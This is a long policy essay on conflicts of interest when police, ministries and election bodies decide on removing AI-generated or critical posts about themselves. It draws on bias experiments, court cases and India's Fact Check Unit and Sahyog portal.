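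This line of research has held up only partly. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Students who knew their role beforehand again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data assigned most of the credibility to no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication successful, partly because participants who knew which side they were on weighed the legal arguments in its favour, which accounted for the whole drop in settlements. That seems generous, since the replication supports the direction of the effect but gives little reason to trust its original size.

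Firmer evidence comes from *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann 2020), in which 391 law students at two leading American schools argued a real insider-trading case in groups of three. Students were randomly assigned to speak for the government, which was appealing, to speak for the defendant, or to play a Supreme Court justice. Afterwards, each predicted who would win. Half of those who had spoken for the government predicted a government win, compared with 40 per cent of the justices and 20 per cent of those who had spoken for the defendant. Most students had received their role less than an hour before. Some first read a reminder that they were no longer advocates and should answer as neutral observers, but it made no detectable difference.

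Spamann points out that a gap of 30 points is consistent with 70 per cent of the students having no bias at all, so the result doesn't mean that everyone is biased. It still complicates the argument against self-adjudication, because the students had nothing to gain from either prediction and 40 minutes in a role were enough to produce the gap. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner 2012), which studied people assigned to the prosecution or the defence in a criminal case, found that the bias persists after the role ends. An investigator who prepares a complaint for an institution, or a private firm hired to do so, may therefore acquire a bias from the work itself, so removing the stake is not enough if the same person or firm then adjudicates.

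### From students to institutions

None of these experiments made an institution the judge of its critics. But loyalty to a group can distort perception even when people have nothing personal to lose. Babcock and colleagues cite a 1954 study in which Princeton and Dartmouth students watched the same rough football match between their universities and counted the fouls. Each side saw more fouls by the other team than that team's own supporters did. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) also describes a field study of Pennsylvania teachers' unions and school boards, in which negotiators' ideas of fairness leaned towards their own side. That study was not an experiment, and negotiators may exaggerate on purpose when surveyed, so it adds only modest support.

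Some features of institutions should weaken the effect. A police officer has only a small personal stake in the station's reputation, and several people, perhaps including a lawyer, may handle a notice. But colleagues who share a loyalty are poor checks on one another, and superiors notice who defended the force. Most institutions also have nobody whose job is to speak for the person who made the post, so the officials who decide never hear from the person who bears the loss. This corresponds to a low *s* in the model, even if the officials feel no hostility toward that person.

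Biased estimates would make the total loss larger than the table shows. If the institution in the model overestimates *p* by 0.1 for every post, it will remove posts whose true probability of being harmful is only 0.1. It then removes 40.5 legitimate posts out of 100, and the total loss rises from 340 to 410.

### Judges whom somebody has insulted

Courts have had to apply the rule to themselves. The cases most like that of an institution judging content about itself are those in which a judge punished someone for insulting that same judge.

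In the 1960s Richard Mayberry stood trial in Pennsylvania for prison breach and holding hostages. He represented himself and insulted the judge throughout the trial. After the jury convicted him, but before sentencing him for those crimes, the judge found Mayberry in contempt of court on 11 of the trial's 21 days and gave him one to two years for each, 11 to 22 years in total. In *Mayberry v. Pennsylvania* (1971) the US Supreme Court set the contempt sentences aside and held that Mayberry was entitled to a hearing before a different judge. Justice Douglas, writing for the court, thought that anyone so cruelly slandered was unlikely to stay detached enough to judge fairly.

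The court did not require an insulted judge to stand aside in every case. The trial judge could have punished Mayberry on the spot if that was needed to keep order in the courtroom, but once the trial was over, another judge could take the matter without any loss. Seven years earlier, in *Ungar v. Sarafite* (1964), the court had let a judge try a witness for contempt after the witness loudly complained that the same judge was badgering him and suppressing evidence. It would not assume that judges were too sensitive to deal fairly with resistance to their authority or heated criticism of their decisions. American law therefore treats personal abuse differently from criticism of how somebody does the job.

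The European Court of Human Rights went further in *Kyprianou v. Cyprus* (2005). Michalakis Kyprianou, a defence lawyer in a murder trial in Limassol, was cross-examining a police officer when the judges interrupted him. He asked to withdraw from the case and accused the judges of passing notes to one another while he spoke. After a short break, the same judges convicted him of contempt and sent him to prison for five days. The Grand Chamber, the court's largest formation, found that he had not been tried by an impartial tribunal.

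The Grand Chamber reached that result on two grounds, one concerning the appearance of bias and the other bias itself. The judges had acted as complainant, witness, prosecutor and judge, which alone gave an observer good reason to doubt their impartiality. Their words and conduct also counted against them, because they had written that they felt deeply insulted as persons and had imposed a severe penalty very quickly. The Grand Chamber declined to lay down a general rule for contempt of court in other countries, so the judgment is narrower than its reasoning might suggest.

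The overlap of roles in *Kyprianou* is nearly the same as in Kerala. A police notice is milder than prison, but Kyprianou had a reasoned decision and an appeal, and Mayberry had a transcript. The journalists whose posts Facebook and Instagram took down had no hearing beforehand. The Commission could fairly rely on *Ungar*, since most of the posts about the seal criticised its work and did not abuse anybody. But the American court's trust in judges in that case rests on their training, their security of office and the certainty that a higher court can read the record. A police inspector who answers to the complainant during a campaign has none of these protections.

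### The case for letting institutions decide

Public law has never followed the maxim consistently. Vermeule lists legislators who set their own pay and draw their own districts, judges who rule on requests that they step aside, and agencies that write rules, investigate breaches and decide the resulting cases. He concludes that pointing out a violation of the maxim proves nothing. One has to ask whether anybody could avoid the conflict and, if so, whether the benefits of avoiding it would outweigh the drawbacks.

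Administrative agencies are the best precedent for self-adjudication. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), a doctor challenged a Wisconsin medical board that could investigate him, bring charges and then suspend his licence. The US Supreme Court held that combining these functions does not necessarily create an unconstitutional risk of bias. Courts presume that officials act with honesty and integrity, and the challenger has to overcome that presumption. The court also warned that a strict rule would "bring down too many procedures designed, and working well" in a complex government. A cyber police unit could argue that if a medical board may combine these functions when a doctor's livelihood is at stake, the unit may do so when acting against a post.

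The *Withrow* court, however, recognised that the risk of bias is too high to tolerate in some situations, such as when the adjudicator has a financial interest in the outcome or has been the target of personal abuse or criticism from the party before him. It relied on *Mayberry* for the second situation. The Wisconsin board had investigated the doctor, but he had not mocked the board. *Withrow* therefore helps a regulator that judges other people's conduct much more than an institution that judges attacks on itself.

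A stronger reply is that the people best informed about a matter often have a stake in it, so excluding them can leave the decision to someone impartial but ignorant. In the model, an outsider who knew nothing about the 100 posts, and so had to treat them all alike, would cause a loss of 500 whether he removed everything or nothing. The injured institution would cause a loss of 340, despite its bias.

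An outsider can know much less than the institution does, though, because he only needs to place each post on the right side of the threshold. With the same numbers, each post in 100 that he misplaces adds 5 to the impartial judge's loss of 250, so he does better than the institution as long as he misplaces fewer than 18. This assumes that his mistakes fall evenly across all posts. Real mistakes would cluster among the close calls, where each adds little to the loss, so he could make more of them and still do better.

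An outsider makes fewer mistakes when the institution can pass on what it knows. Some knowledge is hard to put on paper for a commission, and Vermeule's example is a legislator's feel for the communities in a district. Most of what an institution knows about a fake is easier to convey, such as the real polling date or the entries in a police station's custody records. But the police have no special knowledge of whether a satirical clip does more harm than good.

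The outsider's greatest weakness is speed. Alexander Hamilton argued that the president should have the power to pardon rebels, even though they might be the president's friends, because the "loss of a week, a day, an hour, may sometimes be fatal." A false notice that the polls have moved to Thursday can do all its damage in an afternoon. In the model, a slow outsider who makes no errors loses his advantage over the institution once about a quarter of the harm from the posts he removes has happened before he rules. That leaves plenty of time to rule on a post that circulates for weeks, but perhaps only an hour or two for a fake posted on the eve of an election.

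### When nobody impartial is available

Sometimes every possible judge has the same stake. American federal judges have sued over cuts to judicial pay, and any judge who heard the case would gain or lose by it. In *United States v. Will* (1980) the Supreme Court heard such a case under the doctrine of necessity. Bayer sums up the doctrine with a phrase from an earlier judgment, "where all are disqualified, none are disqualified." Vermeule is not persuaded, and suggests that if a case cannot go ahead without a biased judge, perhaps it shouldn't go ahead. The best defence he can find for hearing such suits is that they protect the independence of the courts, which benefits the public.

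The doctrine of necessity rarely applies to AI content, because somebody else can nearly always decide. A court or regulator could judge a post that mocks a police force. A ministry that wants to rule on claims about itself, as the Indian government did when it planned its Fact Check Unit, could ask a judge instead. The hard case is a supreme court under attack, such as Brazil's, which opened its own inquiry into false news about its justices. Where the doctrine does seem to apply, Vermeule's suggestion is easier to follow with a post than with a salary dispute, because the institution can leave the post up and answer it.

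An outside decision-maker may also be independent in name only. Politicians who create an independent body can choose members who suit them, or undo its independence when they dislike the results. Vermeule cites Arizona, where in 2011 the governor and the state senate dismissed the chair of an independent commission that drew electoral districts. James Landis, who defended the American agencies in the 1930s, argued that judges have their own biases and tend to apply the views of an earlier generation. These are good reasons to compare the likely bias of each possible decision-maker, but they do not make the choices equal. A judge with old-fashioned opinions about the internet still has no personal interest in whether people mock the police in Merlimau.

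Letting an outsider decide whether content about an election body is harmful also gives the outsider power over that body. The American framers let Congress set its own pay partly because, in Hamilton's words, "Those who pay are the masters of those who are paid." Suppose an election commission needed a government ministry's approval to have a forged polling notice removed. The minister's party would probably be standing in the election, and the ministry could delay the request or bargain over it. That would be worse than letting an oversensitive commission decide for itself. This is an argument for giving the decision to a court rather than to the government of the day.

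### Motivation and substitute checks

Injured parties also do work that nobody else will do, which Vermeule calls institutional energy. Justice Story, an early member of the US Supreme Court, defended the power of each house of Congress to judge its own members' qualifications on the grounds that no other body had the same motive to protect it. The Zurich experiments partly support him, since victims punished cheaters enough to make cheating unprofitable and bystanders did not. An outside adjudicator with no stake and a long queue might let real forgeries stand because nobody pressed the case.

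This argument supports giving injured institutions a strong position as complainants, able to search for fakes, collect evidence and press the adjudicator for a decision. It does not require letting them make the decision as well. The victims in the experiments were motivated to act, but they were also more severe. Separating the roles of complainant and adjudicator can preserve that motivation while limiting the severity.

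Vermeule finally replies that reformers can often reduce the danger without moving the decision to someone else. The framers let each house of Congress expel its own members but required a two-thirds vote, so that a bare majority could not use the power against its opponents. American agencies must use different staff to prosecute and to judge, though agency heads are exempt. An injured institution could likewise publish its reasons, pay compensation for wrongful removals or let a separate internal unit decide.

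Some of these checks would be worth having. Compensation raises *s* because the institution then bears more of the loss it causes. The evidence from business students who wrote down the weaknesses in their own case suggests another easy check, which is to require officials to set out the best case for leaving a post up before they demand its removal. That evidence comes from bargaining, though, and officials under pressure could reduce the requirement to a form they fill in without thinking. Separate staff who answer to the same superiors, like the two inspectors in Kerala, provide less protection than they appear to.

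### How far the argument holds for AI content

The case that an institution has a stake in the decision is strongest when the content criticises or mocks it, and weaker when a forger uses its name to cheat the public. In the Jeju robbery, the police and the householder wanted the same thing. One test is whether the institution would also seek the removal of an equally false clip that flattered it. An election office would want a clip with the wrong polling date taken down even if it made the office look good, whereas a police force that pursues only unflattering clips is protecting its image.

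There is decent evidence that having a stake in a decision shifts individuals' judgement, but little evidence that it does so for institutions. The effect was large in Spamann's experiment, while the effect in the mock lawsuit shrank when the study was repeated. A cautious reader might expect a moderate bias in many officials, though not all, that good intentions or a reminder will not remove. That bias matters in a system that handles thousands of posts, because a small change in the threshold for removal takes down many legitimate ones.

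An institution reviewing AI content about itself usually has to decide whether the item is synthetic and whether it is harmful. Independent experts can often check the first decision, but bias is harder to detect in the second, where an institution's dislike of criticism can most easily go unnoticed. Showing that a clip is AI-made does not show that it is harmful, since satire is often AI-made too. A takedown also makes bias harder to detect because it removes the content outsiders would need to examine.

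Institutions might also be persuaded that outside judgment is in their own interest. When a police force announces that a damaging video is a fake, people who already distrust the force have little reason to believe it. They have more reason to believe the same finding from a court or an outside laboratory. This helps honest institutions most, because they have the strongest interest in people believing the truth.

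The argument therefore holds against an injured institution making the final decision to remove critical content, but it does not apply to complaints, rebuttals or the supply of evidence. Urgent removals fall between these cases. *Mayberry* suggests how to treat them, since the trial judge there could act at once to keep order but could not decide the punishment afterwards. By analogy, an institution could have a post suspended briefly, and the suspension would lapse unless an outsider confirmed it. This works well for the fake polling notice. It works less well for the journalist whose accurate post about an election body is suspended for two days in the last week of a campaign, because its intended readers may have voted by the time the outsider restores it.

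## Police and ministries that can demand removal

The power of a police force or ministry to act on its own judgement depends on what happens to a company that refuses its demand. A company that defies a binding order commits an offence. A company that ignores a notice like the Kerala police's may lose its safe harbour. If officials have only asked a company to apply its own community rules, it can refuse, usually without consequences.

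Indian officials use several powers to get content removed. Section 69A of the Information Technology Act lets the central government order a block outright, and the Supreme Court upheld that power in *Shreya Singhal* in 2015. According to Verfassungsblog's *The Bombay High Court Dismisses the Ministry of Truth* (2024), the judges relied on its safeguards. The government must consider the block necessary, may act only on a few listed grounds, and must record its reasons in writing so that people can challenge them. The weaker powers have fewer safeguards, and officials who use them often deny that they are judging anything.

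### India's Fact Check Unit

On 6 April 2023, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology amended the rules that platforms must follow to keep their safe harbour. Platforms would have to make "reasonable efforts" not to host anything about the "business of the Central Government" that a government Fact Check Unit had identified as "fake or false or misleading". The rule covered all such information, including AI content. Kunal Kamra, a stand-up comedian who mocks politicians, challenged it in the Bombay High Court four days later, and the Editors Guild of India and the Association of Indian Magazines then challenged it too.

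Justices Gautam Patel and Neela Gokhale heard the case and disagreed in January 2024. Much of the dispute was about whether the unit would be a complainant or an adjudicator.

In *Kunal Kamra v Union of India*, Gokhale (2024) saw the government's fact-check unit as a complainant. In her view, a ministry could already report a post to a platform as any user can, and the unit would now do this for all departments, with the platform applying its existing policies. Solicitor General Tushar Mehta, for the government, said the platforms had wanted the change because they could not check claims about government policy. Gokhale also accepted that a platform could leave a post up and attach a disclaimer. According to Supreme Court Observer's *Challenge to the IT Rules 2023*, she thought it unfair to attribute bias to the unit's members merely because the government had appointed them. She considered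 a court the "sole arbiter", since anyone aggrieved could go to one, and found the challenge premature because nobody had yet abused the power.

In *Kunal Kamra v Union of India*, Patel (2024) viewed the government's fact-check unit as an adjudicator. The rule required platforms "not to host" content the unit had flagged, and he did not think this wording allowed them to host it with a disclaimer. A company that kept the post would lose its immunity and could face prosecution. Since platforms could not safely disagree with the unit, its opinion would decide whether a post stayed up, and the rule made the government "a judge in its own cause".

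Patel then listed the safeguards of a court that the unit would lack. The person who wrote the post would get no hearing and no chance to rebut the finding. The unit would not have to give reasons or disclose its evidence. A user could complain to the platform's grievance officer, but that officer would not know the basis for the finding either. Mehta had assured the court that the unit would apply legal standards such as proof beyond reasonable doubt. Patel replied that nothing in the rule required this, and that a unit that did so would be taking over the work of the courts.

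Gokhale's reading is possible because "reasonable efforts" is a loose phrase. But it depends on companies being willing to test how loose the phrase is, and Facebook and Instagram's response in Kerala suggests that most would not. The government could have met part of Patel's objection by writing the disclaimer into the rule.

The government's strongest argument, made by Mehta, was that it was best placed to supply the correct facts, and that the unit would compare posts with official records. Patel answered that the Life Insurance Corporation and the State Bank of India presumably know their own business too, but nobody lets them rule on what others write about it. He also did not accept that the government was defenceless, since it can reach the whole country and even shut down the internet in a region. Its press office, the Press Information Bureau, already published corrections on subjects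 from defence to elections, and he thought those were enough. He saw no reason for more protection against "deepfakes about the Central Government" than against deepfakes of film actors or cricket stars.

The split left the rule's validity unresolved. In March 2024, shortly before a general election, the government formally set up the unit, and the Supreme Court suspended it the next day. On 20 September 2024 a third judge, Atul Chandurkar, sided with Patel and struck the rule down. He wrote that the unit "in a sense is the arbiter in its own cause", according to Bar & Bench's *Five reasons why Bombay High Court struck down IT Rules Amendment*. He also rejected the argument that the chance to go to court afterwards cured the problem, relying on *A.K. Kraipak v. Union of India*, a 1969 Supreme Court case about an official who sat on a selection board while himself a candidate. The official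 had withdrawn when his colleagues discussed him but had helped to judge his rivals, and the court set the selection aside.

The conflict of interest was only one of several grounds for striking down the rule. *Judgment Matrix* (Gupta, 2024) compares the three opinions. Patel and Chandurkar also found the rule's key words vague, objected that it covered digital media but not print, and held that it went beyond the restrictions on speech that India's constitution allows. An independent fact-checking unit would therefore have removed the conflict, but the court could still have struck down the rule on the other grounds. To restore the rule, the Supreme Court would have to disagree with the majority on several points.

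The government appealed. On 10 March 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but refused to suspend the Bombay ruling in the meantime, according to Supreme Court Observer's *SC issues notice in Union's appeal on IT Rules 2023*. Chief Justice Surya Kant said that online misinformation could be dangerous and affect public institutions, but that any system of regulation would need clearly defined safeguards. The Press Information Bureau still publishes rebuttals. A party's pleading reproduced in an order of the Delhi High Court (2026) mentions one from 10 June 2026 about social media claims concerning a minister's visit. Readers can compare such a rebuttal with the post it disputes, which the struck-down rule would have made much harder.

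### Singapore's ministers

Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019 openly gives ministers a power that the Indian government tried to create through a safe-harbour rule. A minister who considers a statement of fact false, and thinks it in the public interest to act, can issue a binding direction to the person who made the statement or the platform that carries it. The minister can order the statement's removal, or leave it up and require a correction notice alongside it. The Act does not stop ministers from acting on statements about their own departments.

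A recipient who wants to challenge a direction first asks the minister to change or cancel it and can then appeal to the High Court, but must normally comply in the meantime. The court may set the direction aside if the statement is true or is not a statement of fact.

This design has two advantages over the Fact Check Unit. The minister has to publicly identify the statement and take responsibility for the decision, and a correction notice leaves the disputed statement up for readers to judge. But the Act treats a statement as false if it is misleading, in whole or in part, which gives ministers much of the discretion that troubled the Bombay judges. Chandurkar's point about later review also applies. Even if an appeal eventually succeeds, the official version stays on the speaker's own page until then, and only people with money and patience will appeal.

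### Notices through the Sahyog portal

Two weeks after Chandurkar's ruling, Verfassungsblog published a warning that the government could get the same result through a different rule. Rule 3(1)(d) of the 2021 rules already obliged platforms to remove unlawful information once an official agency notified them, and it contained no reference to fact-checking units. The home ministry had by then developed the Sahyog portal, whose name means "cooperation". The idea followed an earlier Delhi High Court order about platforms that were slow to answer the authorities, and was not a response to the Bombay ruling.

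The notices are based on section 79(3)(b), which the Kerala police also cited. X, whose owner challenged the system in court, argues that this section only describes when immunity ends, and that an official who wants a post blocked must use section 69A or get a court order.

| | Section 69A order | Section 79(3)(b) notice |
|---|---|---|
| Who can issue it | Central government | Designated officers of central and state ministries and police forces |
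| Grounds | A short list, including state security and public order | These, plus decency, morality, contempt of court, defamation and any other legal prohibition |
| Procedure | Blocking rules of 2009, with recorded reasons | Shorter procedure, with no hearing for the user |
| If the platform refuses | Criminal offence | Possible loss of safe harbour and prosecution over the post |

The most important ground here is defamation, which Section 69A does not list, so the central government cannot use that power simply to protect someone's reputation. But a police force or ministry that sends a notice can allege defamation, including of itself, and is the first to decide whether the allegation is right.

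India's Ministry of Railways faced this conflict of interest in a case that did not involve AI. In February 2025, a crush at New Delhi railway station killed 18 people. The ministry, which runs the railways, told X to remove 285 links to posts about the disaster within 36 hours, citing ethical norms against showing the dead. That was a respectable reason, and relatives may well have agreed with it. But the footage was also evidence of how the ministry had managed the crowd, and the ministry chose which links to list. An outsider might have removed close-ups of bodies and kept footage of the packed platforms.

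X asked the Karnataka High Court to declare the system unlawful and lost on 24 September 2025. *Analysis of X Corp v Union of India Judgement*, by SFLC.in, a digital rights group that opposes the ruling, summarises Justice M. Nagaprasanna's reasoning on each issue. He held that X, as an American company, could not rely on the right to free speech, which India's constitution gives only to citizens. He also held that *Shreya Singhal* concerned older rules and did not control the new ones. He considered the section 69A procedure too slow, because the harm would be done before officials had gone through the "rigamarole".

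The government told Nagaprasanna that the portal was an administrative convenience for agencies that had struggled with duplicate notices and missing contact details, and that only section 69A gave the power to issue binding orders. On that account, a notice informs the platform, which then decides for itself whether to remove the post. Nagaprasanna accepted this, yet elsewhere in the judgment he wrote that an officer "directs" the removal of content within a fixed time, and he called the notices "orders in consonance with the law". Because officers cited the criminal provision they thought a post had broken, he inferred that they did not act on a whim. But citing a provision does not establish that the post broke it, and under this system only the officer decides whether it did before the deadline.

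Since February 2026 that deadline has been three hours, down from 36, which leaves a company's lawyers little time to read a notice, review the post and object.

#### The government's defence

The government has a serious case for speed. A faked intimate image or a fraudster's clone of a banker's voice does damage quickly, and a procedure designed for a few sensitive blocks a month could not cope with thousands of such complaints. In October 2026 the Supreme Court discussed using the Sahyog portal to detect and remove child abuse material, and said its "expectations from the portal" went well beyond what the portal could yet do, according to Hindustan Times' *Sahyog Portal could detect, remove child abuse material* (2026). In a case about deepfakes, the Gujarat High Court also directed X to join the portal, and X asked the court to modify the direction, as LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High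 Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026) reports.

These uses don't raise the problem that the Railways ministry's demand did. Police who report child abuse material aren't protecting their own image, and they would report it whoever appeared in it. That defence covers most of what people want the portal for, but not notices in which officials complain about posts on their own work. The government could require someone outside the sending body to approve those notices and keep the fast procedure for everything else.

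It has added some internal checks instead. An amendment of October 2025 allows only officers of at least the rank of deputy inspector general to issue police notices, and requires a reasoned explanation and a monthly review by a more senior official. These rules are sensible, but the reviewer still works for the government that sent the notices, and the rules may be hard to enforce. X sent the journalist Sachin Gupta two notices about his posts. He said the demands came from police inspectors in two districts of Uttar Pradesh, and *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’* (Singh, 2026) reports his claim that senior officers in both districts knew nothing of them. One post showed a Hindu activist announcing that he would perform a ritual at an Islamic seminary, and the other showed pilgrims blocking a highway. Gupta complained that officials were pursuing people who report hate speech and violence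 instead of those responsible for it.

#### How many notices, and who can check them

Nobody outside the system has a reliable count of the notices. Using India's freedom of information law, SFLC.in obtained a figure of 179 requests to nine companies. The Indian Express used the same law and counted over 2,300 orders to 19 platforms between October 2024 and October 2025, as The Wire reports. The smaller figure may be older. Meta's figures, which cover every legal ground and not only Sahyog, show more than 41,000 items restricted in India in the second half of 2025, nearly three times as many as a year earlier, according to Singh. None of these totals separates notices in which officials complained about criticism of themselves from notices about fraud or abuse, a breakdown needed to judge how much harm the conflict of interest does.

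Even a person who receives a notice may not learn much from it. In November 2026 SFLC.in went to the Delhi High Court over two demands against its X account. According to webindia123's *Delhi HC to hear SFLC's plea challenging takedown notices* (2026), the group had posted that it doubted the authenticity of a legal letter it had received from somebody claiming to represent the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh, a Hindu nationalist organisation close to the BJP. X then forwarded demands in the name of the Delhi Police. One, dated 2 November, covered 42 links, including the group's entire account and four of its posts. The grounds given in the demands included defamation and hate speech.

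SFLC.in could not tell whether the notices were real, so it asked the police and X. Its petition called them "purported" notices because they did not give full details of any court order or complaint behind them. If the notices were genuine, the police had tried to silence an organisation that campaigns against such notices. A forgery would mean that someone had impersonated the police to exploit a system in which companies obey within hours. The demand to remove a whole account over a few posts resembled one that the Kerala High Court had found excessive in July.

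Kumar Nayan, a political commentator and satirist, challenged the blocking of his X account, and in September 2026 the Delhi High Court asked the central government to respond (Thapliyal, 2026, *Delhi High Court Seeks Centre's Stand On 'Nehr Who' Plea*).

The larger challenges are on hold. X and DigiPub, an association of online news publishers, had appealed against the Karnataka ruling, while Kamra and a senior lawyer, Haresh Jagtiani, had brought new cases against the portal in Bombay. The government asked the Supreme Court to take over all four. On 22 July 2026 the court suspended the High Court proceedings while it considered the request, as Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal* reports, and the Bombay judges then adjourned their two cases indefinitely. Hearing the cases together may well produce a clearer answer, but the portal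 keeps running in the meantime. In 2024, by contrast, the court suspended the Fact Check Unit while the challenge to it continued. Until the court rules on the portal, most users will get no further review of a notice after the officers who send it have considered it.

### Requests under a platform's own rules

Gokhale's description of the Fact Check Unit as an official who complains like anybody else fits the third kind of power much better. A police force can report a post to a platform for breaking the platform's own community rules, and the company decides what to do. London's Metropolitan Police have reported drill this way, a style of rap whose lyrics and videos they believe can provoke gang violence. The police had a stake in those decisions because they were responsible for preventing the violence, though they were not complaining of an insult. They also knew the local meaning of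 a lyric far better than a moderator did.

When police request removal without a formal notice, the company decides and can refuse. Refusing may still be difficult if the police say they expect a stabbing. A moderator who cannot check that claim faces much the same choice as one given three hours to comply with a legal notice, though the risk is bad publicity rather than prosecution. In a country like India, the moderator also knows that the same force could send a formal notice the next day.

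A request can also be harder to challenge than an order. When the company removes a post under its own rules, the user usually learns only that the post broke them. There may be no official act to challenge in court, and the police never have to explain their reasoning in public. When Meta blocked Satheesan's interview in Kerala, outsiders could not have told whether the police or the company had chosen to block the whole video.

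### What "false", "misleading" and "insulting" leave to the official

A vaguer standard leaves more room for an institution's stake to influence its decision. In the earlier numerical model, an impartial judge and an injured institution disagree about posts with a 20 to 50 per cent chance of being harmful. A vague standard puts more posts in that range because fewer are clearly harmful or clearly harmless.

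"False" is the most definite of the three words. An election office can prove the polling date, and a laboratory can often show that a clip is synthetic. But Patel pointed out that much political argument is about disputed facts. During the COVID-19 pandemic, others published figures for deaths and vaccinations that differed from the Indian government's. He also imagined the Financial Times or the Economist reporting statistics on India's performance that the government rejects. A unit checking such a report against "the evidence on record" would be checking it against the government's own numbers.

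"Misleading" depends on what a viewer is likely to conclude, and a true statement can mislead. Mehta asked the Bombay judges to treat the word as adding nothing to "fake or false", but Patel and Chandurkar both refused because that would mean deleting it from the rule. He offered ten pages of dictionary entries to show that the words were capable of "mathematical precision", but also argued that nobody can define them exactly and that everyone recognises a falsehood when they see it. He repeated the second argument in the Supreme Court in March 2026. The Wire reports that when lawyers for the other side asked who would run the unit, he replied, "When we see it, we know it is fake." Most people do recognise most fakes, but the remaining cases are a problem when the person judging the post is also its subject.

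Gokhale read the rule's words in their ordinary meaning and thought they covered only deliberate deception, so satire, opinion and criticism were safe. Mehta gave the same assurance in the Supreme Court. A good-faith official would probably follow it, but he would still have to recognise satire of his own minister, and Patel noted that the text of the rule contained no such exemption.

A complaint that content is "insulting" rests mostly on the complainant's own reaction. No fact about the posts of the seal could have refuted the Kerala police's complaint that they insulted the Election Commission. Some of the government's phrases in the Karnataka case depend on the reader's reaction in the same way. According to SFLC.in, its lawyers argued that officers act only against unlawful information, and gave as examples content "defaming the Nation" or "showing the Nation in a poor state". A genuine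 video of a collapsed bridge would fit the second description. Nagaprasanna held that a legislature may use general words and leave judges to work out their meaning. That is true of ordinary criminal law, where a judge interprets the words before anyone is punished. Under the notice system, a police officer or civil servant interprets them first, and the post has usually been removed before a judge considers the case.

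### Officials who call genuine material fake

Officials can also misjudge content by claiming that something real is AI-generated. In April 2023 a political opponent released two audio clips in which Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, then finance minister of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, seemed to accuse members of his own party of corruption. He said the clips were fabricated. Rest of World, a technology news site, had specialists test them. They judged the second clip authentic but could not determine whether the first, which was of poor quality, was real.

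In September 2025 a video showed somebody dropping a bag from an upper window of the White House. The president's staff indicated that it was real and showed a contractor at work. Donald Trump later told reporters that it was probably AI-generated, and joked that he might blame AI in future if something really bad happened. He may not have known what his staff had said. Officials can make honest mistakes about whether a video is real, and they will make them more often as AI video becomes more convincing.

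Three political scientists, Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, tested whether such denials work. In five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, they showed people reports of real scandals involving politicians, in some cases followed by the politician's claim that the story was misinformation. The claim won back some support when people had read about the scandal, and worked better than apologising or keeping quiet. It did little when they had watched a video of it. The experiments took place before anyone could make a realistic clip with a sentence of instructions, and viewers who have since learned to distrust video may have become easier to persuade.

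The participants could see the report and weigh the denial against it. A politician with no power over platforms has to hope that people believe the denial over the evidence. An official who can also demand removal doesn't have to be more convincing than the evidence, because the public can no longer see the clip but still has the denial. In Kerala, Kelkar's office admitted that the letter with the BJP's seal was its own. If it had called the letter an AI forgery, the police could have sent much the same notice to the same companies. Under the three-hour rule, a moderator in another country would have had until mid-afternoon to find out that the office was wrong.

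## Election bodies acting on content about themselves

Kelkar's office is part of an election body. Such bodies have a better justification than most institutions for judging content themselves, because polling day is fixed and they know better than anyone else when, where and how the election takes place. Whether that justification is good enough depends on what the content is about.

### Voting information, candidates and criticism

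False voting information misstates when, where or how people vote, and fabrications of candidates show them saying or doing things they never said or did. Criticism of the election body accuses it of bias, incompetence or fraud, which makes the body a party to the dispute, unlike the other two kinds of content. The accusation may be true, mistaken or invented.

| Kind of content | Example | What can settle it | Position of the election body |
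|---|---|---|---|
| False voting information | Signs at Australian polling places in 2019, in colours like the electoral commission's, that misled people about casting a vote | Electoral law and official notices | Keeper of the record |
| Fabrication of a candidate | A 2025 video in which a British MP appears to change parties | The person depicted, or an original recording | Bystander |
| Criticism of the election body | A claim that election staff falsified turnout figures | Evidence that the body itself usually holds | Party |

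The Federal Court found that the Australian signs, which were in Chinese script, broke a law against misleading electors about casting a vote (Maley, *Managing electoral disinformation*). The High Court had earlier read that law narrowly in *Evans v Crichton-Browne* (1981), as covering deception about how to carry out a choice but not about whom to choose.

Maley groups false voting information with attempts to discredit a result, since both concern the electoral process, but the two need to be separated when deciding who should judge them. One of his examples of discrediting is the 2023 complaints about how the Australian Electoral Commission handled referendum ballots marked with ticks or crosses. He points out that its approach was legally correct. But people may object to a lawful rule, and a commission that classed the objection as disinformation would be ruling on a complaint about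 its own conduct.

Politicians sometimes disown genuine recordings, so a candidate's denial doesn't always settle whether a clip is fake. An election body that is independent of the parties has no reason to prefer either finding, but it does have a reason when the clip depicts the person who runs the election, as in the Kerala video of the Chief Election Commissioner.

### India's 11,000 posts

In its April press note, the Election Commission of India counted the 11,000 posts over the five weeks from 15 March 2026, during elections to five legislative assemblies. That is a little over 300 a day, and not all of them involved AI. The Commission held platforms to the three-hour deadline for AI content that was "misleading or unlawful".

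Because the total mixes removals with rebuttals, it could describe a large censorship operation or an energetic press office. The Commission gave no breakdown.

Nobody can calculate an error rate from the total either, because that would require the number of posts officials examined and left alone, the number of removals people challenged, and the number that officials or courts reversed. Meta mistakenly blocked the Satheesan interview in Kerala during those five weeks, and an outsider cannot tell whether it is among the 11,000.

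The Commission does publish exact figures on speed. By the same date, people had lodged 323,099 complaints through C-Vigil, an app for reporting breaches of the campaign code, and staff had resolved about 96 per cent of them within the 100-minute limit. These figures don't measure whether staff resolved the complaints correctly.

One of the Commission's categories for the posts was "false narratives against polling process or machinery". This would cover both a forged notice of the polling date and a complaint that the voting machines, or the officials in charge of them, are unreliable. Only the complaint would criticize the Commission. Counting the two kinds of post separately would be easy and would show how often the Commission acted on criticism of itself.

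### South Korea's deletion requests

South Korean law gives officials less room for interpretation. Since a 2023 revision, the Public Official Election Act has banned deepfake videos in election campaigns during the 90 days before a vote. People who manipulate videos to help elect or defeat a candidate face up to five years in prison, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Authorities vow 'strict punishment' for the creation, spread of AI deepfake videos*. Staff of the National Election Commission therefore only have to decide whether a clip is a deepfake and whether somebody used it to campaign, not how harmful it is. The drawback is that the ban also covers harmless clips.

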